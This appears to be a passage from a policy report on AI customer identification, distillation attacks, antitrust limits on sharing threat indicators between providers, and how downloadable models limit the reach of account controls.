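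Even the existing protection for cyber threats is insecure. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that Congress had extended it only through September 2026.

Others doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, a practicing lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

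Much of this argument is about joint delays to new models rather than detecting misuse. AI executives have also discussed slowing releases together, and the Senate bill would cover some coordinated delays and restrictions. An agreement to delay products can raise prices or protect market leaders, which sharing a list of suspicious addresses can't do. OpenAI already shares information about distillation, so antitrust law evidently doesn't prevent all sharing, though lawyers may remove details that investigators would want in order to comply with it. Congress could protect the exchange of indicators without settling the dispute over joint delays.

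### The law on identifying customers

US measures on customer identification and distillation have mostly aimed at cloud companies, foreign copiers and sellers of accounts, rather than at ordinary users of AI models:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Make cloud companies identify foreign customers | Still only a proposal in March 2025 |
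| Executive order, June 2026 | Set up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity | Signed |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | List and penalize foreign copiers and account sellers | Approved in committee, 43–0; not yet law in mid-November 2026 |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protect some sharing from antitrust claims | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Produce voluntary standards for detecting distillation | Introduced in October 2026 |

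The Commerce proposal stems from a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and report when those customers used the service to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as neither enacted nor final in a copy from March 2025. The proposal covered rented computing infrastructure, so even a final rule might not have applied to a company that only sells answers from its own model.

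The government has also restricted access to hosted models directly. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Because export controls restrict foreign access, a provider that hasn't verified its users may have to either check everybody or close the model. This gives it a reason to verify customers even if no law requires it.

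The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in April, would penalize foreign companies that knowingly sell accounts to help banned foreign users get around location limits. It would exempt services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet to express themselves freely. As introduced, the bill does not cover American sellers.

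The bill lets officials infer model copying from the volume and timing of requests, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Providers use most of the same signs, although a match with a release schedule is weak evidence by itself.

The bill defines an attack broadly. Training a model on another model's answers can qualify just by violating the owner's terms, even if the user has one honestly registered account. Any foreign person who does this counts as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. Under the original text, that could include a student team in Canada. The committee amended the bill before approving it, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and may have narrowed its scope.

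PRIA says the bill would also give developers a confidential channel to the Commerce Department and could put offenders on a public list for up to five years. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

The more modest AI Cyber Defense Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to start working with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary standards for stopping them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). A common definition would help companies exchange indicators, because one company can't interpret another's warning without knowing what the other counted as an attack.

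Europe's main rules on advanced models include little about who uses them. Ansari found that the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is based on the computing power used to train a model, and that neither this threshold nor Britain's nonstatutory approach covers how a model is later used. Privacy law does affect identity checks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry.

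Since January 2023, China's rules on deep synthesis have required providers of services that generate text, images and other media to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or an identity card. These rules don't help an American provider identify a Chinese customer who comes through a reseller abroad.

### A common duty or a shared blacklist

The argument for making every provider verify customers is partly about competition. If only one company asks for a passport, it loses some honest customers to rivals that don't, and people planning misuse can easily use those rivals instead. Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies would have put the same duty on all of them. A common duty for AI providers would remove the advantage of being lax and let providers tie each ban to a stable identity.

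Mandatory verification would also cost small companies more per customer. Suppose a verification program costs $500,000 a year to run. That is one cent per customer for a provider with 50 million customers and $100 for a start-up with 5,000. The investment firm a16z (2026) made a similar point about unclear antitrust rules, arguing that small companies may abandon legitimate projects because they can't afford an investigation. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the difference in cost per customer is real. Lawmakers could reduce that difference by requiring verification only for the most capable models, which few small companies develop.

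Shared bans pose a greater risk to small developers who buy access. Suppose six providers each wrongly ban 0.1 percent of their customers, independently of one another. A developer who uses all six has about a 0.6 percent chance of at least one wrongful ban, but can almost always keep using the other five. If the providers automatically copy each other's bans, the developer has that same chance of losing access to all six.

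The Frontier Model Forum includes "potential threat actors" among its examples of what members may share, though it hasn't said that they share lists of banned customers. Its public descriptions don't mention any way for an accused person to learn of a report or correct it. Providers could make it less likely that one company's error shuts a customer out of the whole industry by requiring their own evidence before acting on another company's indicator, deleting indicators after a fixed period and telling every recipient when they reverse a ban. These rules would also let some real offenders back in.

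### Models that need no account

People who can't get an account, or don't want to show a passport, can download a model and run it themselves. The model's developer then has no logs of their use and no account to close. Ansari reviews arguments that highly capable downloadable models make controls at a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and that restricting access may move the risk elsewhere.

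The gap between downloadable and closed models therefore limits how much account controls can achieve. If a downloadable model can do something nine months after the first closed model, even perfect controls at every closed provider would delay misuse of that ability by only about nine months. The gap varies by task. On Brown and colleagues' hazardous biology questions, the downloadable Qwen3-235B did no better with GPT-5's help, so banning its user from every closed provider would have made no difference.

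Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, can shrink the gap between them. Meserole warned that when a developer openly releases the distilled model, anybody can use the copied capabilities without the original safeguards. Stopping a large distillation campaign may therefore also delay misuse by people who never had an account with the provider.

The largest downloadable models still need more computing power than most people own, so many users have to rent it. The cloud company then has an account, a payment record and perhaps a verified name, but it may not have access to the prompts. Smaller models can run on a home computer, in which case no company has any of these records.
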